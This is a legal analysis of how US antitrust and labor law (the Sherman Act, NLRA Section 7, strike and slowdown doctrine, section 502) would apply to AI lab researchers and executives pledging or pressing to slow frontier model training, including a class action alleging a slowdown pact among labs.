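A bill in Congress has the narrower stated purpose of settling how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 23 July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and the theft of models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think antitrust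 law may deter legitimate cooperation on security.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine cosponsors from both parties for a House version. Even if the bill passes, it would not obviously allow labs to agree on a cap, because it is about sharing risk information.

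AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. This was his personal opinion, but he leads the FTC, one of the two agencies that would write the guidance.

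These proposals are meant for companies, and employees might gain little from them. The research venture law, for example, protects people who make or carry out a contract for a joint venture. A group of researchers who refuse to do work their employers want done would not qualify.

### When an executive's words count as the company's

*Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026, shows how a plaintiff might use executives' public statements. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. They are suing only the companies. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

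According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and statements by named executives, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Dario Amodei's September essay as the offer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. That is rather weak evidence of guilt, since careful people also ask whether their plans are legal.

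The companies can argue that praising an idea does not amount to promising to carry it out. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. The September exchange did not obviously settle when anyone would stop or for how long. OpenAI's later disclosure that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks gives the plaintiffs another fact to allege, but companies can cooperate on safety without slowing down. A web search found no ruling in the case.

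The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as evidence in their antitrust case against the signers' employers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they see the senior employees' signatures as an early stage of the coordination.

The statement is poor evidence of an agreement to slow down, since it only asks for the government's help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that companies may lobby for regulation or an exemption. But *Pennington* allows a judge to admit lawful lobbying as evidence of what people meant by their other conduct, so plaintiffs can still quote a legal petition that an executive signed.

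Whether an executive's signature commits the company depends partly on whether outsiders could reasonably believe the executive had authority to sign for it. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers at an engineering society used its name to cast doubt on the safety of a boiler part. One of them worked for a competitor of the part's manufacturer. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law because the volunteers appeared to act with its authority, even though it had not approved the plan and gained nothing from it.

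A chief executive who signs a petition "in a personal capacity" has a good argument that he is speaking for himself. That phrase would help him much less if he promised that his lab would not train models above a stated size, because he can usually make the lab keep the promise. A plaintiff would look at whether he used his title, whether the company publicized the statement, and above all whether the lab changed its plans afterward. When Jeff Dean and others signed the brief supporting Anthropic, they made an argument to a court and promised nothing about Google's products.

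Founders vary more than chief executives in their power to commit a company. A founder who has left, or stayed on only as a researcher, may be famous but have no such power. Another may have no management job but control enough votes to choose the board. John Schulman's comment that labs should begin designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily was a proposal, and showing that any lab had accepted it would take much more evidence.

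Even proposing an agreement can create legal exposure if the proposal is specific enough. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors on a call that the company would compete less aggressively on price if its only rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge under the FTC Act even if the rival never accepts. The case concerned higher prices rather than AI safety, but Anthropic has also made its intentions depend on its rivals, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic was describing a policy it hoped governments and others would help create. A message to one competitor proposing a date and a size limit would carry far more legal risk.

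An executive's participation can also harm researchers who have never met him. Suppose Lab A's chief executive joins the pledge, while researchers at Labs B and C continue to act against their employers' wishes. He can stop his own lab's large training runs knowing that staff at B and C have promised to obstruct theirs. If the researchers agreed to this, a plaintiff could argue that they had combined with a business to restrain its rivals, and they could lose the labor exemption even if they had written the pledge as a demand about working conditions. If he only praised the pledge after reading about it, the plaintiff would have a much harder time showing that he and the researchers had agreed on anything.

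## Whether safety demands count as protected concerted activity

The NLRA covers most of the researchers at Labs A, B and C, but it protects them only when they act together to improve their own lot as workers. A safety demand meant to protect everyone else may fall outside it. The law does not cover the people who run a company, so Lab A could fire its chief executive for joining the pledge, and federal labor law would not help him.

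### How a section 7 claim works

Berger points out in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* that Section 7 protects employees who act for "mutual aid or protection" even if they have no union. A fired researcher has a good claim if she is an employee under the Act, acted with others for a purpose it covers, and was fired for doing so.

The Act defines employees broadly and does not require them to work for the same company. It expressly covers professional staff, so high pay or a doctorate does not disqualify anyone. It does exclude independent contractors.

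Acting in concert usually means acting with other employees or on their behalf. In the 1980s the NLRB held that the Act did not protect Kenneth Prill, whose employer fired him after he refused to drive a truck with faulty brakes and reported it to the authorities. The Board reasoned that he had acted alone, even though bad brakes endanger everyone on the road. One person can still act in concert by trying to start group action or by taking a group's complaint to management.

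In *Miller Plastic* (2023), the Board went back to considering all the circumstances when deciding whether an employee's activity is concerted, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*. It still rejects some individual objections. In May 2026, it ruled against a GE Appliances employee who was fired after she objected to mandatory overtime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

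The signed pledge at Labs A, B and C is plainly concerted, whereas antitrust law favors researchers who act alone. A researcher who, acting entirely on her own, refuses to work on large training runs is safe from Section 1, but Lab A can fire her much as Prill's employer fired him.

The NLRB's lawyers must also show that the protected activity helped motivate the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway, but changing its explanation can seriously weaken that defense. In May 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected a software company's shifting explanations for firing an employee who had made a spreadsheet for sharing salaries, according to the NLRB (2026).

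An employee who wins normally gets her job back with backpay. The Board cannot fine the employer or award punitive damages, and it deducts from backpay what she earned elsewhere after she was fired. A researcher who joins another lab within a week may therefore be owed very little salary, even if she lost a large amount of unvested stock.

She would have a better chance of recovering such losses under *Thryv* (2022), in which the Board began to order compensation for all direct or foreseeable financial harm. Proskauer's *NLRB Refrain from Overturning Biden-Era Precedent for Now* (2026) describes a January 2026 case about an ambulance squad in which the Board again ordered this compensation, along with reinstatement and backpay. But the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have rejected such damages, while the Ninth Circuit has upheld them, as the law firm Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) explains.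 An employer can appeal in any circuit where it does business, so a San Francisco lab with an office in Texas could appeal to the Fifth Circuit.

Cases can also take years. In July 2026 the Board agreed with a judge's January 2022 ruling that a Detroit company had unlawfully fired two employees for union and other group activity, including picketing (NLRB, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026) describes procedures that require an employee to submit initial evidence within two weeks of filing a charge and then wait until an investigator is available. Reinstatement in 2030 would come far too late for the researchers' purposes.

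### Research leads, team managers and senior scientists

Supervisors have almost no protection under the NLRA. The Act defines a supervisor as someone with authority to hire, fire, promote, reward, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such action, using independent judgment. Any one of these powers is enough. The employer has to prove that an employee is a supervisor, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kentucky River* (2001).

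At an AI lab, a team manager who decides whom to hire and writes the reviews that set people's pay is clearly a supervisor. A research lead who hands out tasks during a training run is a harder case. Under the Board's *Oakwood Healthcare* decision (2006), directing other people makes the lead a supervisor only if she is held accountable for their performance, so that she gets a worse review when they do badly. Directing AI agents does not make anyone a supervisor, because the Act refers to authority over other employees.

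The Board would look at each person's duties more than their job title. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they joined last month or lead a large project.

The Act expressly excludes supervisors, but the exclusion for managerial employees comes from the courts. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), buyers in a company's purchasing department wanted a union. The Supreme Court held that the Act excludes all employees who "formulate and effectuate management policies", even if they have nothing to do with labor relations. It sent the case back to the Board, which decided that these buyers did not have enough discretion to count as managers.

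*NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) poses a greater risk to researchers. The Court held, five to four, that the university's full-time professors were managers because together they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. Justice Lewis Powell compared the university to a factory and wrote that the faculty determined "the product to be produced".

Few lab researchers have that much power. Powell also noted that the Board treats engineers and architects who lead project teams as employees, even when they do much of the planning and evaluate team members. A senior scientist who designs a training run and carries it out once executives approve it is probably an employee too. A scientist on the committee that decides whether a model is safe to release, and whose recommendations the company almost always follows, looks more like the professors. The scientists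 with the most influence over safety decisions may therefore have the least legal protection if they are fired for signing a safety pledge.

The Board makes a narrow exception for supervisors. In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), it held that an employer may fire a supervisor for joining in employees' protected activity, but not for refusing to commit unfair labor practices against them. A team manager at Lab A might therefore have a claim if the lab fired her for refusing its order to punish the people who had signed, but she would have none if it fired her for signing.

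### Supporting other companies' employees and lobbying lawmakers

The researchers do not lose protection by acting with people at rival labs. The leading case is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant on their own time. Besides reporting union news, the newsletter urged them to oppose a "right-to-work" provision in the state constitution and criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that it had no control over either subject.

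The Supreme Court ruled for the employees. It held that section 7 protects employees who support workers at other companies, and those who appeal to legislators to improve their position as workers. It also warned that the link between an activity and employees' interests can become "so attenuated" that the Act no longer applies. The Court left the Board to work out where that happens.

In *Kaiser Engineers* (1976), the Ninth Circuit held that the National Labor Relations Act protected engineers who, fearing for their jobs, wrote to members of Congress to oppose easier immigration for foreign engineers. A letter asking Congress to slow the automation of AI research would have a similar claim to protection if it focused on researchers' jobs. "Pacing the Frontier" has a weaker claim because it mainly addresses the wider dangers of automated AI development. Signatories whose employers endorsed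 the statement may have little need for the Act's protection.

The NLRB's lawyers have treated advocacy for some political causes as protected when the cause affects workers directly. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes a memo about Mexican-American workers whose employer fired them for missing work during a national "day of action" by immigrants. The NLRB's lawyers concluded that the workers had acted for their mutual aid and protection. But in 2020, they cited *Eastex* and still found another worker's political advocacy unprotected.

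Amazon fired two technology workers who had publicly supported its warehouse staff. An internal NLRB memo directed the agency's Seattle office to issue a complaint, and Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021).

"We Will Not Be Divided" is different because the Google and OpenAI staff who signed it were supporting Anthropic's policy toward the Pentagon, not the working conditions of Anthropic's employees. But if Lab B fired people for refusing to work on large training runs, researchers at Lab A who demanded their reinstatement would be supporting other workers in a dispute about their jobs. That demand would be much easier to protect than the original one about training runs.

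### Patients, clients and the public

Cases involving health workers have tested whether the Act protects complaints about other people's safety as well as employees' own. In *Orchard Park* (2004), two employees of a nursing home in New York State called a state hotline to report excessive heat in the building. Staff worked in the same heat, but the employees had expressed concern only for the residents. The Board held that the Act did not protect the call.

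The Second Circuit had reached a different result in *Misericordia Hospital* (1980), which involved a nurse who helped prepare a critical report for the body that accredits hospitals. The report dealt partly with staff shortages, which endanger patients and overwork nurses. The court held that the Act protected her because the report concerned the nurses' own working conditions.

An AI lab's safety team could rely on the second case. If five people have to do testing that needs fifteen, they are overworked and the public gets a worse evaluation. A letter about staffing would address both problems. A letter that mentioned only catastrophic risk would have the same weakness as the call about the heat, even if the same five people wrote it.

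Recent rulings suggest that a complaint about a project is not a workplace complaint merely because the employee works on that project. In April 2026 the Board upheld the dismissal of a Korean Resource Center employee who had sent an email about one of the organization's projects. It agreed that he had acted in concert but not for the mutual aid of his coworkers, and that he would have lost protection anyway because of the email's language, Bloomberg Law reported. The Board may reach the same conclusion about researchers who write to management about a dangerous model.

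### Decisions about what to build

Employers must bargain with a union over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but usually not over what they make. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, but not over the decision itself. The Court gave "product type and design" as an example of decisions with only an indirect effect on employment.

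The size of a training run is close to this example. The strongest exception would be a model that the lab intended to use in place of its researchers. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. Researchers could argue that replacing them with a model is similar. If they succeeded, their union would have a right to bargain over using the model internally, but not obviously over training it or selling it to others.

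Section 7 covers more than the subjects of mandatory bargaining. Eastex could not have bargained with its employees over the federal minimum wage, but the newsletter was still protected. So a lab's right to refuse to negotiate over model size does not mean that it may fire employees who ask for a limit. That right does make it harder to argue that the limit concerns them as employees.

The closest precedent for staff who want more say over a product is a dispute at the *Santa Barbara News-Press*. Reporters objected to the publisher's interference in their coverage and started a union campaign, whose demands included restoring journalism ethics. The paper fired several of them. In *Ampersand Publishing* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not protect the campaign, because its main aim was to limit the publisher's control over the paper's content. The reporters also wanted a union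 contract, but the court held that this did not make the campaign protected.

This decision rested heavily on the publisher's First Amendment right to choose what to print. An AI company might claim a similar right over what its models write, but would find it harder to claim one over the size of a training run. The D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction is also a problem for the researchers. The court can hear an appeal from any NLRB decision, wherever the employer is based, so a lab that lost before the Board could choose the court that had ruled against the reporters.

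### Why the NLRB's lawyers sided with Microsoft

In 2026, the NLRB's lawyers applied several of these rulings to tech workers who objected to a customer. They gave their reasoning in a two-page email dated 10 July, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). The agency released the email around the start of September, according to Redmond (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

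In May 2024 Microsoft employees and an outside group, No Tech for Apartheid, started a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid. Their petition asked the company to end its contracts with the Israeli government for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. It also asked Microsoft to ensure the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees by protecting their speech and fundraising on its internal platforms. Microsoft did not punish anyone for the petition.

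Later that year, two employees organized a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. They invited all employees and advertised the event publicly. Security staff repeatedly told them to move it to public property nearby. They held it on campus anyway, with loudspeakers and a large crowd, and Microsoft fired both for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions.

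The lawyers concluded that the protest was not for mutual aid or protection, so Microsoft could lawfully fire its organizers. The protest's aims were to make Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli government, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza, and raise money for humanitarian relief. The May petition had included a demand about employee safety, but the invitation led to the petition only through a digital toolkit that linked to it. The lawyers did not think this made employee safety one of the protest's aims.

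One of the employees argued that Microsoft's work for Israel could damage its reputation, then its profits, and eventually its employees' pay. The lawyers rejected this argument as too indirect. They added that the Act does not protect efforts to change a business's basic direction or to "influence the product", even if such efforts affect the company's finances. They cited a 2016 Board decision about a dance charity, whose staff had pressed it to serve the local community better, and a 1980 decision about a social service agency.

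That passage weakens the case for protecting the pledge at Labs A, B and C, which is an open attempt to influence a product. It would also defeat the common argument among AI employees that a scandal or disaster would make their shares worthless. Shares are part of their pay, but the link between that pay and the training run is about as indirect as the one the lawyers rejected.

The email is legal advice from the General Counsel's office, not a decision by the Board. Decker (2026), in *September 4, 2026*, notes that it binds nobody but indicates how the General Counsel will probably approach such cases. This distinction does little to help the two Microsoft employees, because the lawyers told the regional office to dismiss their charge unless they withdrew it, and courts do not review the General Counsel's refusal to bring a case.

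Other lawyers think the question is still open. Hugh Murray, quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, called these cases highly fact-specific and thought a Board under another administration could decide them differently. The facts do matter in the Microsoft case. If the invitation itself had demanded protection for Palestinian and Muslim staff, the conclusion in the lawyers' email would have been much harder to justify.

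### Google's sit-ins and Home Depot's apron

The 50 employees Google fired after protests in April 2024 had a similar complaint. The protesters objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's joint cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. They held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including in the office of the head of its cloud business. Google accused the employees it fired of disrupting work, but the organizers said some of those employees had not taken part.

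The fired workers filed a charge with the NLRB, arguing that the protest was directly connected to their working conditions. The board does not appear to have published a ruling. If the Microsoft email is a guide, the workers would have to show that the sit-ins had a workplace aim beyond ending the contract. Occupying an executive's office is a separate problem, since employees can lose protection because of how they protest, even when their cause qualifies.

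A petition to rehire the employees Google fired over their sit-in might be easier to defend than the sit-in itself. Employees who object to a colleague's dismissal are usually acting for mutual aid, whatever the colleague did. In the software company case, the protected activity also included chats in which three coworkers shared their frustration over the first employee's dismissal.

*Home Depot* (2024) is the most helpful recent decision for employees with a political cause. A worker at a Minnesota store wrote "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on his apron and refused to remove it. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, explains that the Board protected him because his message grew out of employees' earlier complaints about racial discrimination at that store. The Board added that improving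 working conditions need only be one of the employees' objectives, even if others matter more to them.

The Eighth Circuit refused to enforce the Board's order in 2025, but for other reasons, so it did not reject this reading of mutual aid. Decker considers the Microsoft email a departure from *Home Depot*, but the lawyers did apply the Board's test, though strictly. They distinguished the cases by how directly each message related to a workplace complaint. In a footnote, they wrote that the General Counsel disagrees with *Home Depot* and will ask the Board to overturn it.

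Employees who mix workplace and product demands depend heavily on this decision, and even now mixing them can be risky. In 2017 Google fired an engineer over an internal memo that criticized its diversity policies and argued that biological differences partly explained why fewer women worked in tech. Lawyers at the NLRB (2018) assumed that he had acted in concert and for mutual aid. They found that only some of his statements were protected, and concluded that Google had acted lawfully because it fired him only for the unprotected ones. A lab could similarly say that it fired a letter's organizers only for the paragraph on stopping a training run, not for the one on working hours.

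### How far the new Board majority has moved

Republicans gained a 3-1 majority on the Board on 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed James Macy, a Republican, and gave David Prouty, a Democrat, a second term. The other two members, chairman James Murphy and Scott Mayer, are Republicans. One of the five seats is empty, according to the law firm Foley's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026).

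By custom, the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes. From January until August it had two Republicans and one Democrat, and it left the most disputed Biden-era decisions alone. *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (Teachout, 2026) described Macy's arrival as supplying the missing vote.

On 23 September, the NLRB's new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, reversing one that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. But the decision relied on procedural findings, which left the Board's own view of such outbursts unclear, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

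It was a modest start, and *Home Depot* and *Miller Plastic* do not appear to have been overturned since. The Board has to wait for suitable cases, and Taft expects reversals to come one at a time over the 12 to 24 months from August.

General Counsel Crystal Carey's *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) lists precedents she wants the Board to change, including *Miller Plastic* and *Thryv*. *Home Depot* is not on the list, but she describes the list as incomplete. She has told regional offices to apply existing law until the Board acts.

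These changes would hurt AI employees in different ways. Without *Miller Plastic*, one researcher who raised a concern at a staff meeting might find it harder to prove that she was acting for a group, but forty people who had signed a pledge would not. Losing *Home Depot* would hurt the forty more, because the Board might then consider the main purpose of their pledge, which for most of these researchers is to prevent a catastrophe rather than to improve their working conditions.

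The Board has still ruled for employees in ordinary disputes under a Republican majority, as it did in July against the Detroit company. Researchers who complain about pay or hours can still expect the Board to handle their case in a fairly conventional way.

### Three wordings of one demand

Suppose the researchers at Labs A, B and C are deciding how to phrase their demand about training runs above the stated size. They are considering three drafts:

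1. No lab should begin such a run until an outside evaluation shows that it will not endanger the public.
2. No lab should begin such a run until an outside evaluator confirms that it has enough staff to do the work safely, with limits on each person's hours and protection against threats to employees.
3. Any employee may decline to work on such a run until an outside evaluation is in place, without losing pay or the job.

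The first draft is probably unprotected. The researchers ask for nothing on their own behalf, which was also the weakness of the nursing home employees' call, and the General Counsel's lawyers would call the draft an attempt to influence the product. The researchers' fear of a catastrophe would not help, since everyone else faces the same danger.

The second draft is the most likely to be protected, because staffing, hours and physical safety are working conditions on any reading of the Act. Its weak point is the evaluator's role. The demand would still concern the workplace if the evaluator could block a run only over conditions for staff. But if the evaluator could also block a run because the model might help someone build a weapon, the lab would say that the researchers had hidden the first draft's demand in the second.

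The third draft also has a good claim to protection, since a right to decline work is a term of employment. The Board held in *Fresh & Easy* (2014) that mutual aid depends on the objective goal of an activity, not on the employees' private motives. A researcher can therefore be seeking a workplace right even if she wants it because she fears extinction. The draft ranks second because the lab could argue, as it would in an antitrust case, that the right was really a cap. Even if the Act protects the demand, it may not protect someone who starts refusing assignments before the lab has agreed.

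Combining the researchers' three drafts could work under *Home Depot*, because one genuine workplace objective is enough. Publishing the demand about the public separately would be safer, because the workplace demand could then be judged on its own if the Board changed the test or the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal. Each call to action would also need to state the workplace demand directly, since two links were too many for the Microsoft organizers.

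## Which ways of speaking out, refusing work or resigning keep legal protection

Employees whose demand is protected by the NLRA can still lose that protection by how they pursue it. Suppose the researchers at Labs A, B and C ask for a right to decline work on large training runs, and the NLRB accepts this as a workplace demand. The labs cannot legally fire them for striking if they stop all work to get it, but probably can fire them if they refuse only the large runs and keep doing the rest of their work.

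### Walking out

In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the leading case on walkouts, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven nonunion machinists in Baltimore who left work because their shop was too cold. They had complained about the cold before. On 5 January 1959, the furnace was out of order and the temperature outside fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit. The men went home minutes after their shift began, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court ruled that the walkout was protected even though the men had made no specific demand first and the company was already repairing the furnace. It considered the reasonableness of their decision to walk out irrelevant, and it held that a company rule could not require workers to get the foreman's permission to strike.

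A lab can stop paying people who strike for better pay or conditions, but it may not fire them. They remain employees, according to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*, though the lab may replace them. If the replacements are permanent, the strikers have to wait on a preferential hiring list when the strike ends, according to the NLRB's *Right to Strike and Picket*. The Supreme Court has allowed permanent replacement since *Mackay Radio* (1938).

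Lab A might also give the strikers' tasks to its own AI models. An employer may refuse to take strikers back if it has eliminated their jobs for a genuine business reason unrelated to the strike. Lab A would argue that automation had made the jobs unnecessary, and the strikers would argue that Lab A had automated the jobs because of the strike. The older cases are about human replacements, so they give little guidance.

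An employer may not permanently replace employees who strike over its violation of the NLRA. If Lab A illegally fired two organizers and their colleagues walked out in protest, the lab would have to take the colleagues back. But the colleagues would be taking a risk, because the NLRB would decide only later whether the firings were illegal.

Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against sudden damage to the employer's property. In *Glacier Northwest* (2023), the Supreme Court let a concrete company go ahead with a lawsuit against a union whose drivers had walked out while their trucks were full of wet concrete. Researchers who walk out during a training run probably do less harm, because labs save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the last one. A team that walked out and left AI agents running unsupervised would face more legal risk under this rule.

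### Refusing only some tasks

Labor law does not protect employees who stay in their jobs but jointly refuse to work on making models more capable, because it treats their refusal as a partial strike. Some people who worry about AI advise lab employees to do this and leave the company to decide whether to fire them. An employee who stays keeps her salary and her access to colleagues unless the company fires her, and firing her might embarrass the company.

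After their employer, Vencare, announced wage cuts in 1998, five therapists and other rehabilitation staff at a nursing home refused one morning to see patients until someone from senior management met them. While they waited, they caught up on paperwork and helped with the filing. Vencare fired them for insubordination. The NLRB ruled for the employees, but in *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003), the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the board's order.

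The court quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that an employee "can not work and strike at the same time". Strikers normally give up their pay and risk replacement, and an employer is entitled to know whether its staff are on strike. The five had told their supervisor they did not expect to be paid, but the judges thought this made no difference. The judges added that the group might have kept its protection by staying in the building and doing nothing. They were sympathetic, noting that the five seemed to know no labor law.

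The Sixth Circuit also cited an NLRB ruling about graduate teaching fellows at Yale, whose strike was also partial because they withheld their students' grades but kept writing recommendation letters. Researchers who refuse to work on a large training run but continue their safety research are in a similar position, as are people in the United States who hold "research strikes" of the kind that DeepMind staff in London have discussed.

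There is nothing wrong with asking for different work, and a researcher who changes projects with her manager's agreement is not on strike. If the manager says no and she still refuses the assigned work, her refusal is unprotected, so the NLRA would not stop Lab A from firing her or leaving her with nothing important to do. The lab might well choose the latter to avoid the publicity of firing her.

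Overtime is a partial exception. The NLRB presumes that a single joint refusal to work overtime is protected, so researchers who all went home at the end of a normal day shortly before a big launch would have a better case than those who refused the launch work itself. They would lose that advantage if they repeatedly refused overtime.

### Slowdowns and repeated short strikes

Working slowly is no safer than refusing a task. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), a company cut the pay of the crews who loaded its railroad cars from a piece rate averaging $2.70 an hour to a flat $1.50. The crews then loaded fewer cars, saying they were doing a fair day's work for the new wage. The company never told them how much it expected, and fired them without warning. The NLRB ruled for the company because the men had set their own terms while staying on the job.

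*The Slow-Down, an Unprotected Concerted Activity*, a 1951 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, criticized the decision for pushing workers into full strikes when milder pressure might be enough, and pointed out that many unorganized workers are too insecure to take that risk. The criticism is still valid, but the rule remains in place.

Unlike the loaders, who were open about what they were doing, a researcher who secretly delays a project while telling her manager that all is well has also deceived her employer. If she damages code or data, the company could sue her or ask prosecutors to charge her.

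Employees can also lose legal protection by holding repeated short strikes. OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* traces this rule to a 1949 Supreme Court case about 27 stoppages in five months. The NLRB later extended it to other repeated stoppages, and in 2019 applied it to Walmart workers who had joined a series of strikes. OnLabor argues that the Board has taken the rule much too far.

Abu Baker proposes that AI researchers strike for two weeks to a month and perhaps strike again later. These strikes could lose legal protection as intermittent strikes, because the NLRB describes an intermittent strike as "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again", and the organizers would have published such a plan. The length of the first strike would help their case, since the labs would have time to stop paying the strikers and look for replacements. Their case would also be stronger if a second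 strike responded to something new, such as a lab firing the people who led the first.

### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act looks more promising to people who think their work could kill everyone. Under it, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of ..." do not count as strikers, so they can stop even if their union has promised not to strike.

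In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), coal miners refused to work under foremen who had falsified the mine's airflow records. The Court required objective evidence of danger, not just a sincere fear, and held that the company had removed the safety issue by suspending the foremen until an arbitrator could decide.

*TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* concerned a Tennessee factory that made armor-piercing projectiles from depleted uranium. Workers walked out in 1981 over radioactive dust, and the company hired permanent replacements. The NLRB eventually set a test for dangers that build up slowly. Workers must honestly believe that conditions are abnormally dangerous, have objective evidence for that belief, and stop work at least partly because of it. The danger must also pose an immediate threat to their health or safety. The NLRB held that an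 employer may not permanently replace workers who meet this test.

In 2002 the Sixth Circuit accepted the Board's reading of section 502 but found too little objective evidence of danger. It also blamed the Board for inexcusable delay, so the workers got nothing after 21 years. The judges had deferred to that reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Another court might now decide for itself whether section 502 prevents permanent replacement, or whether it helps employees who have no union contract.

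The words "at the place of employment" in section 502 are a bigger obstacle for the researchers than any of this. Even if Lab A published test results showing that its next model could help someone start a pandemic, the danger would be no greater inside its offices than anywhere else. But a technician who had to handle a pathogen without proper protective equipment to test that model would have a normal section 502 claim.

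The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has a similar rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool* (1980). It protects a worker who reasonably refuses a task that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, when there is no time to get help from the employer or the agency. Unlike the NLRA, it can protect someone who refuses alone, but it too concerns danger to the person doing the work.

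### Criticizing the product in public

In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were picketing in a dispute over their union contract. Some of them then printed 5,000 handbills in which they asked "Is Charlotte a second-class city?" and attacked the quality of the station's programs. The station fired the technicians responsible. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as discharges "for cause", noting that the handbills did not mention the union or any labor controversy.

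The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* still warns that employees can lose protection by publicly disparaging an employer's products without relating their complaints to a labor controversy. An open letter that called Lab A's model a threat to humanity without mentioning working conditions would closely resemble the Charlotte handbills. The letter would be safer if staff said in it that they wanted the right to decline work on the model and explained why.

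Even a clear link to working conditions may not be enough to protect a statement. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota, who were campaigning for paid sick leave, put up posters saying that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. The full Eighth Circuit ruled in 2017 that the posters were too disloyal to be protected. The researchers could reply that AI companies' own executives often warn that AI may be catastrophic, so it is hard to call an employee disloyal for saying the same. This argument would be weaker for a claim about a particular defect in Lab A's latest model.

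In September 2026, two senior Anthropic employees publicly criticized their company shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity. The article mentions no punishment of either man. If they have a supervisor's powers, the NLRA would not have protected them, so they were probably relying on the company's tolerance.

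The NLRA may not protect some AI employees. SpaceX fired several engineers after an open letter criticizing Elon Musk. The NLRB later dismissed their case because SpaceX fell under the jurisdiction of a different agency, the National Mediation Board, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers*. SpaceX also owns the AI company xAI, whose staff might face the same obstacle.

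### Political activity and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits only the government, so it does not stop a private lab from firing someone for a political opinion. It could apply if an official threatened Lab A with the loss of its contracts unless the lab fired staff who opposed military work. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

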